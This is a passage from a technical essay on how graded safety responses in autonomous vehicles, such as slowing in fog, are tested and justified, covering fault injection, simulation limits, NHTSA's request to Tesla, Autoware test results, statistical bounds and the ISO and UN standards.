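where *σ* rises from 0 to 1 as the vehicle approaches a safety limit. Each controller may be safe on its own while the blend is not. If one steers left around a box and the other steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Proving that this never happens takes a lot of work, and the proof may require the trusted controller to intervene earlier than necessary. Safety filters can switch on and off rapidly near the limit.

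Jäger and colleagues instead switch between controllers. On a small mobile robot, the component that decides when to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and its slowest decision took less than a tenth of the control cycle. However, their design can switch among several trusted controllers, so it has more than two states. It is simple because each controller is verified separately, and a car with three fixed speed limits could be verified the same way. A speed cap also never mixes two steering commands, so the objection applies more to blended control than to the stopping rule.

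Gradual control does not always interfere less. On a simple simulated system, the gradual filters in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) were slightly more conservative than the switching ones. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) proposes using both kinds in stages. A first safety layer may switch or adjust gradually, and it returns control freely. If that is not enough, the spacecraft changes to a backup controller and stays with it until a specified condition is met. A last layer acts to prevent total loss. In a car, the speed limit could fall as fog thickens and rise as it clears, while a failed sensor would lock in a lower limit until someone had checked the sensor.

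On-off rules have produced good results in tests. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a monitor to an AI driver in NeuroNCAP, a simulated test of staged near-collisions. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with the better of two new monitors. Nearly every stop in such a test is justified, and no vehicle behind makes stopping dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

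The closest comparison is a simulation by Groß and colleagues, in which a continuously adjusted margin reduced the following distance twice as much as an on-off rule did. They also expect the on-off rule to fall back on its worst case more often when several quantities are uncertain, because each quantity then gets a smaller share of the accepted risk.

Two studies of robots moving among people measured the trade-offs of graded caution. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) removed the part of a safety margin that grows with uncertainty about a person's speed. Collisions with people rose from 7.3% to 12.1% of runs, while timeouts and collisions with fixed objects fell slightly. In *DUGM-R* (2026), a robot with a recovery behaviour that started only when risk was high reached its goal in 76.7% of runs and collided in 13.3%. A much more cautious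 planner reached it in 35.6% and timed out in 61.1%, which leaves about 3% for collisions. The cautious planner is still better if a timeout is less than about a fifth as bad as a collision. That may well be true for a delivery robot, but it may not be for a car that times out in a traffic lane.

None of these studies compared slowing with stopping for the same alarm when other vehicles were following, which is the comparison that matters most on a road.

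The strongest argument for on-off rules is that they put more pressure on the operator to fix defects. A stopped robotaxi blocks a street, strands its passengers and has to wait for help, so the operator has to repair a defect that causes many stops. If the same defect only makes cars drive slowly, the operator may tolerate it for months. In the original example, when an alarm has an 8% chance of being genuine, the expected harm is 9.6 if the car stops and 3.3 if it slows. But if the stops lead to a repair within a week while the slowdowns continue for a year, the slowdowns cause about 18 times as much harm in total.

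An operator can keep up the pressure to fix faults without stopping cars in traffic by counting slowdowns by cause. If a car had to go to the workshop after its third slowdown from the same cause, a dirty lens or failing radar would soon become as inconvenient as under a rule that stopped the car. A software defect that affects the whole fleet needs a limit on the fleet's total slowdowns, because each car might have only one a month.

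## How graded responses are tested and justified

Counting slowdowns shows an operator how often its cars respond to poor perception, but not whether the response makes them safer. A developer that relies on a graded response in a safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) has to defend the claim that the response keeps risk acceptable. Crashes are too rare to test this claim directly in a short time, but the developer can split it into five narrower claims.

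| Claim | What would refute it | Main test methods |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor fires when perception is poor | Perception misses people while the signal stays low | Fault injection, degraded sensor data, fog and glare tests on a track |
| It fires in time | The alarm comes after the last moment at which the response would work | Timed track tests, recorded drives |
| The response is strong enough | The car slows and still hits the obstacle | Simulation with models of perception error, track tests with dummies |
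| A false activation does little harm | A following driver hits the car, or the car blocks a road | Simulation with traffic behind, fleet records |
| Normal driving resumes only when it should | The car speeds up while its view is still too short | Tests in which the fog or fault comes and goes |

Weaknesses in the first three claims compound. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous situations, fires in time in 90% of those, and the response is strong enough in 90% of the cases caught in time, the car is protected in only about 73% of dangerous situations.

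### Making perception fail on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and record how the vehicle responds. Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, mounted three range sensors, a camera and a radar on a research vehicle. When one range sensor failed, a pedestrian disappeared from the data. The software classified the sensor as impaired after receiving no data from it for a set time, then widened the view of the other two. The pedestrian reappeared, but in less detail. A sensor that kept resending old data would have passed this check, so engineers also need to inject frozen, delayed and slightly shifted data.

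Stelzer and colleagues also drove from a parking area into bright sunlight, which impairs this type of sensor. The software shortened the sensor's trusted range and ignored data from beyond it. The team found that such changes take only milliseconds but did not connect them to the car's speed, so the trial does not show whether a response would be strong enough.

Engineers can also add fog to clear recordings. In the usual model, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is

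*t* = e^(−3*d*/*V*),

where *d* is the distance to the object and *V* the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a person 40 metres away keeps 30% of their contrast. With 50 metres, they keep 9%. Running one recording at ten fog densities shows whether the monitor's signal rises in the right order, which a graded response needs and AUROC does not measure. However, artificial fog is usually smoother than real fog, and a learned monitor may respond to traces of the editing.

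Simulations often skip the camera images and add errors directly to a list of the true objects. The error model has to include how long errors last. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a person in half of all images at a certain distance. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her for a whole second is about 0.1%. If each miss has a cause that lasts the whole second, such as something hiding her, the chance is 50%. A simulation that assumes independent misses can therefore make a weak response look safe.

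On a track, engineers can use real fog with measured visibility and choose the hour and direction of travel to get low sun. They can replace people and cars with dummies on flat robots that the test car can drive over. Researchers at the University of Michigan used such robots to test a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, without fog, and it avoided a collision in all ten runs. Even if those runs had been a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Track tests are realistic, but engineers rarely run enough of them to establish a success rate.

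### Why recorded drives cannot settle it

Developers can replay millions of kilometres of recorded driving through a new monitor at little expense, but the replay is valid only until the new response would have changed the car's speed. Suppose the recorded car drove at 50 km/h and the new software would have slowed it to 40 km/h at 1 m/s². Ten seconds after starting to slow, the car would be 24 metres behind its recorded position. The recording contains images from that spot, but the car took them 1.7 seconds earlier, when a pedestrian near the road may have been somewhere else.

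Other road users would also have behaved differently if the car had slowed. A pedestrian who waited for the recorded car to pass might step out in front of a slower one. The driver behind would have braked or overtaken, but in the replay that driver continues at the recorded 50 km/h and passes through the slower car. Counting this as a collision would exaggerate the danger of slowing, but ignoring it would hide the risk of being hit from behind.

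Recorded drives can show whether and when the monitor would first have triggered a response, but not whether the response would have helped. They also cannot show when normal driving should resume, because the camera might have had a clearer image if the vehicle had slowed down.

A simulation that recomputes the scene after every action avoids this problem but depends on its own models. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the Michigan study, identifies unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic behaviour by simulated people as two sources of error. Engineers can repeat some simulated runs on a track and compare the results. An operator could also switch on a new response in a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare how often following drivers have to brake hard in the two groups. That comparison needs no model of human behaviour,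 but it is responsible only after simulation and track tests have shown that the response is unlikely to cause harm.

### A timing plan from NHTSA's letter

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. It asked for a series of time intervals for each condition in which Full Self-Driving recognises poor visibility and hands control to the driver, broken down by severity where the response differs. The list of intervals also works as a measurement plan for other vehicles.

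| What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide | What engineers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time from an obscurity coming into view until the system recognises it | How slow the monitor is |
| Time from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage | How much time the decision uses up |
| Time from detection until any alert to the driver | Whether the alert comes promptly |
| Time from the alert until disengagement | How long the driver has to prepare |
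| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Whether the car makes the driver's task easier |

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h first detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead. It will be able to see only 40 metres inside the fog, so it has to slow to 56 km/h before entering. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 132 metres, which leaves 68 metres, or 2.4 seconds, for recognising the fog and deciding to slow down. If recognition takes 3 seconds and the decision takes 1 second, the car enters the fog at 73 km/h. If each takes 1 second, the car reaches 56 km/h about 12 metres before the fog. Engineers can therefore set 2.4 seconds as the pass mark for recognition and decision combined before the test.

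The first interval is hard to measure when fog thickens gradually, because there is no clear moment when the fog comes into view. Engineers could instead start timing when the detection range becomes too short for the car's current speed. They can measure that range directly on a track, but on the road they have to estimate it afterwards, for example from the distances at which landmarks became visible.

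NHTSA designed its questions for a system with a driver. In a driverless car, the last two intervals would be the time from recognition until the speed first changes and the time until the speed suits the detection range. Neither version covers the return to normal driving, so a full plan also needs to measure the time from when the view recovers until the car speeds up.

The agency also asked for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for the accuracy of its speed measurements in each condition. These figures are needed to check whether a reduced speed is low enough. For each crash, the agency asked how long before impact the last visibility alert came and how fast the car was travelling.

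NHTSA also requested the fleet's monthly mileage in each driving mode. This would give a crash rate for Full Self-Driving as a whole, but not for driving in fog or glare, because the request does not divide the mileage by visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the poor-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise, but a developer can list only the ones it has discovered.

### Quick reactions and weak braking in Autoware

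The Michigan study's results, published in October 2026, show why engineers have to measure how strongly a vehicle responds as well as when. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe in 14 kinds of simulated traffic situation, running each of 783 test cases three times. The software passed a situation only if it had no collision in any run, and it passed 6 of the 14.

The researchers gave the software the true positions of all other road users, and the operating domain was daytime driving in dry weather. Because perception was perfect and no monitor was involved, the results concern only the response. Autoware is a research platform and may not perform as well as commercial systems.

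| Situation | Runs with a collision | When the car began to brake | How hard it braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 102 of 222 | Within 1.5 s in 82 of the 102 | 0.5 m/s² or less on average in 96 of the 102 |
| An oncoming vehicle turns left across its path | 165 of 297 | In the 102 collisions with time to react, 1.8 to 3.2 s late or never | 0.4 m/s² in the median run that braked late |
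| Autoware turns right into a road with traffic | 36 of 111 | At the start of the test in all 36 | About enough on average, but mostly in the last second |
| A person crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 150 | Within 0.6 to 1.5 s | Less than the study's minimum in 41 runs |
| A vehicle cuts in | 0 of 108 | Within 0.1 s | 1.7 to 2.1 m/s² on average in every run |

In the roundabout, a test of reaction time alone would have passed most of the runs that ended in a collision. The car normally drove there at about 16 km/h. Braking at 0.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop from that speed. In the median collision run, it needed to brake at 4.8 m/s², which would have stopped it in 2 metres.

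Average braking is a common measure of response strength, but it can hide braking that comes too late. In the 36 right-turn collisions, average braking was close to what the situation required, but the median in the first half of the run was only about 0.5 m/s². More than half of the speed reduction came in the last second, which was too late. Engineers therefore need to record speed throughout the response, not only its average change.

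No cut-in run ended in a collision, but the braking was not graded. The car braked at about 2 m/s² whether the situation required 0.1 or 4.9 m/s². At crosswalks its braking did increase with the need, but over too narrow a range, so it braked too hard in the easiest cases and too gently in the most demanding ones. Tests concentrated in the middle of the range would not reveal this, so engineers should include the mildest and most severe conditions that the response is meant to handle.

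In six roundabout runs, the car's braking led to a collision. The car reached the merging point first, then braked almost to a standstill just beyond it, and the merging vehicle hit it from behind. A test that checked only whether the car braked would have counted these runs as successes.

Small differences between runs also changed some outcomes. In one run of a case with a right-turning vehicle, the car was 1.25 seconds from a collision when the test began, and it collided without braking. In the other two runs, it had 1.26 to 1.28 seconds, braked and avoided the collision. A developer who ran the case only once could have concluded either that the car avoids this collision or that it does not.

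### Testing the return to normal

The study also measured how long the car took to regain 90% of its speed after a cut-in. It treated 8 to 16 seconds as normal, based on human driving, and Autoware took 14 to 15 seconds in every run. A time range could be set because a cut-in clearly ends when the other vehicle finishes changing lanes. Fog has no such end point, so a test of recovery from poor perception has to compare the car's speed with its actual detection range.

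In a fog chamber, engineers could let visibility rise from 40 to 80 metres for two seconds and then fall back. A car with a suitable hold time stays slow throughout. Engineers should also test cases where the evidence of a hazard disappears but the hazard remains, as could happen during cautious driving on snow. A test that only switches the fog on and off would not reveal a car that speeds up too early in such cases.

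Fleet records can also show when cars resume normal speed too early. If a car's monitor fires again within a minute of the car resuming normal speed, the car probably sped up too soon. An operator can count these cases without waiting for a crash, but the count will miss times when fog returns and the monitor doesn't fire.

### What 1,000 harmless activations prove

Even if a fleet's cars have slowed down 1,000 times because of uncertain perception and nobody has come to harm, the true rate of harm could be above zero. If each activation causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of 1,000 harmless activations in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the rate is no higher than that. For *n* harmless activations, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

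| Harmful outcomes observed | Upper limit after 1,000 activations | Upper limit after 10,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 0.063% |

A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring, because a system that averaged one crash per 763 activations, the rate for hard braking at Cruise, would have a 27% chance of completing 1,000 activations without a crash.

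The crash rate implied by this limit depends on how often a fleet's monitors fire. At the middle setting in the earlier example, a monitor raised 109 alarms per million kilometres. If 0.3% of them caused a crash, that would add one crash every 3 million km. The Michigan researchers used a rate of 3 crashes per million miles for human drivers, or about 1.9 per million km. After 1,000 activations without a crash, the developer still could not rule out that the response alone causes crashes at more than a sixth of the human rate. To lower that limit to 1% of the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 161 million km with no such crash.

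The calculation also assumes that the activations are independent and similar to future ones. If all 1,000 happened on 20 foggy mornings, and whatever made an activation harmless applied to the whole morning, they count as only 20 independent cases, and the limit rises to 14%. The activations also have to include the danger in question. If only 200 happened with another vehicle close behind, the limit for harm to following traffic is about 1.5%.

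Simulation can produce more evidence by making rare dangers more common. The Michigan team trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously more often, then gave each resulting crash a lower weight to compensate. If a test makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times more frequent, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, the team estimated that Autoware would crash once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. A developer could use this method to study false activations by making close followers more common, but the weights are right only if they are based on an accurate estimate of how common such followers are in real traffic.

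### What the standards and rules require

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, fits the timing plan well. It requires mechanisms that detect a fault and bring the system to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time before the fault can cause harm. Fault injection is an established way to check this timing. Continuing at a lower speed can count as a safe state, but only if the developer shows that the risk is not unreasonable. Stelzer and colleagues point out that the standard also lets a system pass responsibility to a driver as a last resort, which is impossible in a driverless car.

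A response to fog falls mainly under ISO 21448, the standard for performance limits. The developer has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and derive a validation target from that, such as a number of kilometres driven without a harmful event. The statistics in the previous part help set that target.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that use AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the suitability of the training and test data, the argument that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after release. NHTSA asked Tesla about similar points, including how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for each version of the visibility monitor. These counts matter because a test set of 100,000 images with only 12 showing dust would provide little evidence of how the monitor performs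 in dust.

The Michigan researchers consider all three standards inadequate for driverless cars because the standards focus on vehicle features and malfunctions and test fixed scenarios. They argue that software based on machine learning can behave differently each time, so it needs repeated tests with statistical results. The roundabout and right-turn collisions support their call for behavioural tests. But the standards also cover faults that such tests would rarely trigger, so a developer needs both.

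The new UN rules for self-driving cars leave much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer. They are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the January draft set no single performance threshold. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, sets minimum detection ranges.

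Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News (2026) reports that their test environments, including virtual ones, have to meet strict credibility criteria. A June 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also have them document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. For a graded response, that would include whether the tool can represent fog, persistent perception errors and drivers who follow too closely.

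Other regulators are still developing their standards and guidance. China plans mandatory standards, based on the UN regulation, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and on verification and validation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment period as ending in July 2027.

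Recording rules will affect how much can be proved from fleet records. A May 2026 proposal for the UN regulation (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) specifies images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a recorded event. This is enough to show an emergency stop, but slowing from 100 to 56 km/h at 1 m/s² takes 12 seconds, so if a collision followed, the images would not show the conditions in which the car began to slow. NHTSA's letter to Tesla covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, which is a more useful window for graded responses.

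### How much credit a learned monitor can earn

In a safety case, the credit for a monitor is the reduction in risk that the developer may attribute to it and to the response it triggers. If the monitor catches a share *c* of dangerous perception failures in time, and the response makes a share *s* of those harmless, the share of the risk that remains is

1 − *c* × *s*.

With *c* = 90% and *s* = 80%, 28% of the risk remains, so the monitor and response cut it by a factor of about 3.6. A perfect monitor would raise that factor only to 5, because the response would still fail in a fifth of cases. If perception never detects a person, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h reduces the impact energy by at most 36%, so the credit for slowing should be correspondingly small.

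The developer also has to prove *c*, the share of failures that the monitor catches. To claim with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90%, the developer has to show that the monitor catches 29 out of 29 independent failures. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, the developer needs 299 out of 299. Independent failures might involve different people missed on different roads, whereas 299 successive images of one foggy street count as little more than one failure.

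Weaknesses that the monitor shares with the detector limit the credit further. For example, five networks trained on the same images all missed the partly hidden stop sign. If a tenth of the detector's failures come from gaps in training data that the monitor shares, *c* cannot exceed 90%, even if the monitor catches every other failure. A monitor that uses radar to check a camera, or that measures the fog directly, is less likely to fail when the detector does.

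A developer of driver assistance might also rely too much on the supervising driver by treating them as a backup for every missed alarm. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility show that this backup can fail, so the developer would have to measure how often drivers intervene in time when no alarm sounds.

How much evidence a monitor needs depends on what happens when it fails to activate. If the developer has shown that 50 km/h is acceptably safe on a street throughout the operating domain, even without the monitor, and the monitor only lowers the speed to 40 km/h in fog, a missed alarm leaves the car at an acceptable speed. The developer then mainly has to show that false activations do little harm. If 50 km/h is acceptable only because the monitor will detect fog, a missed alarm exposes people to a risk that the safety case has not accepted, so all five claims need strong evidence. Developers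 can reasonably use a learned monitor as an extra precaution long before they rely on it to justify the higher speed.

Software updates make strong evidence harder to collect. A fleet of 300 cars that each drive 300 km a day would produce about 300 activations a month at the middle setting. If the developer changes the monitor every month, no version reaches 1,000 activations, and even a month without harm shows only that the rate of harm is below about 1% of activations. The developer can carry over some evidence by replaying the recorded alarms through the new version to check that it fires at the same moments. The earlier activations still count if the alarms match and neither the response nor the rule for resuming normal driving has changed. If the new version fires later or in different places, the developer has to start the count again.
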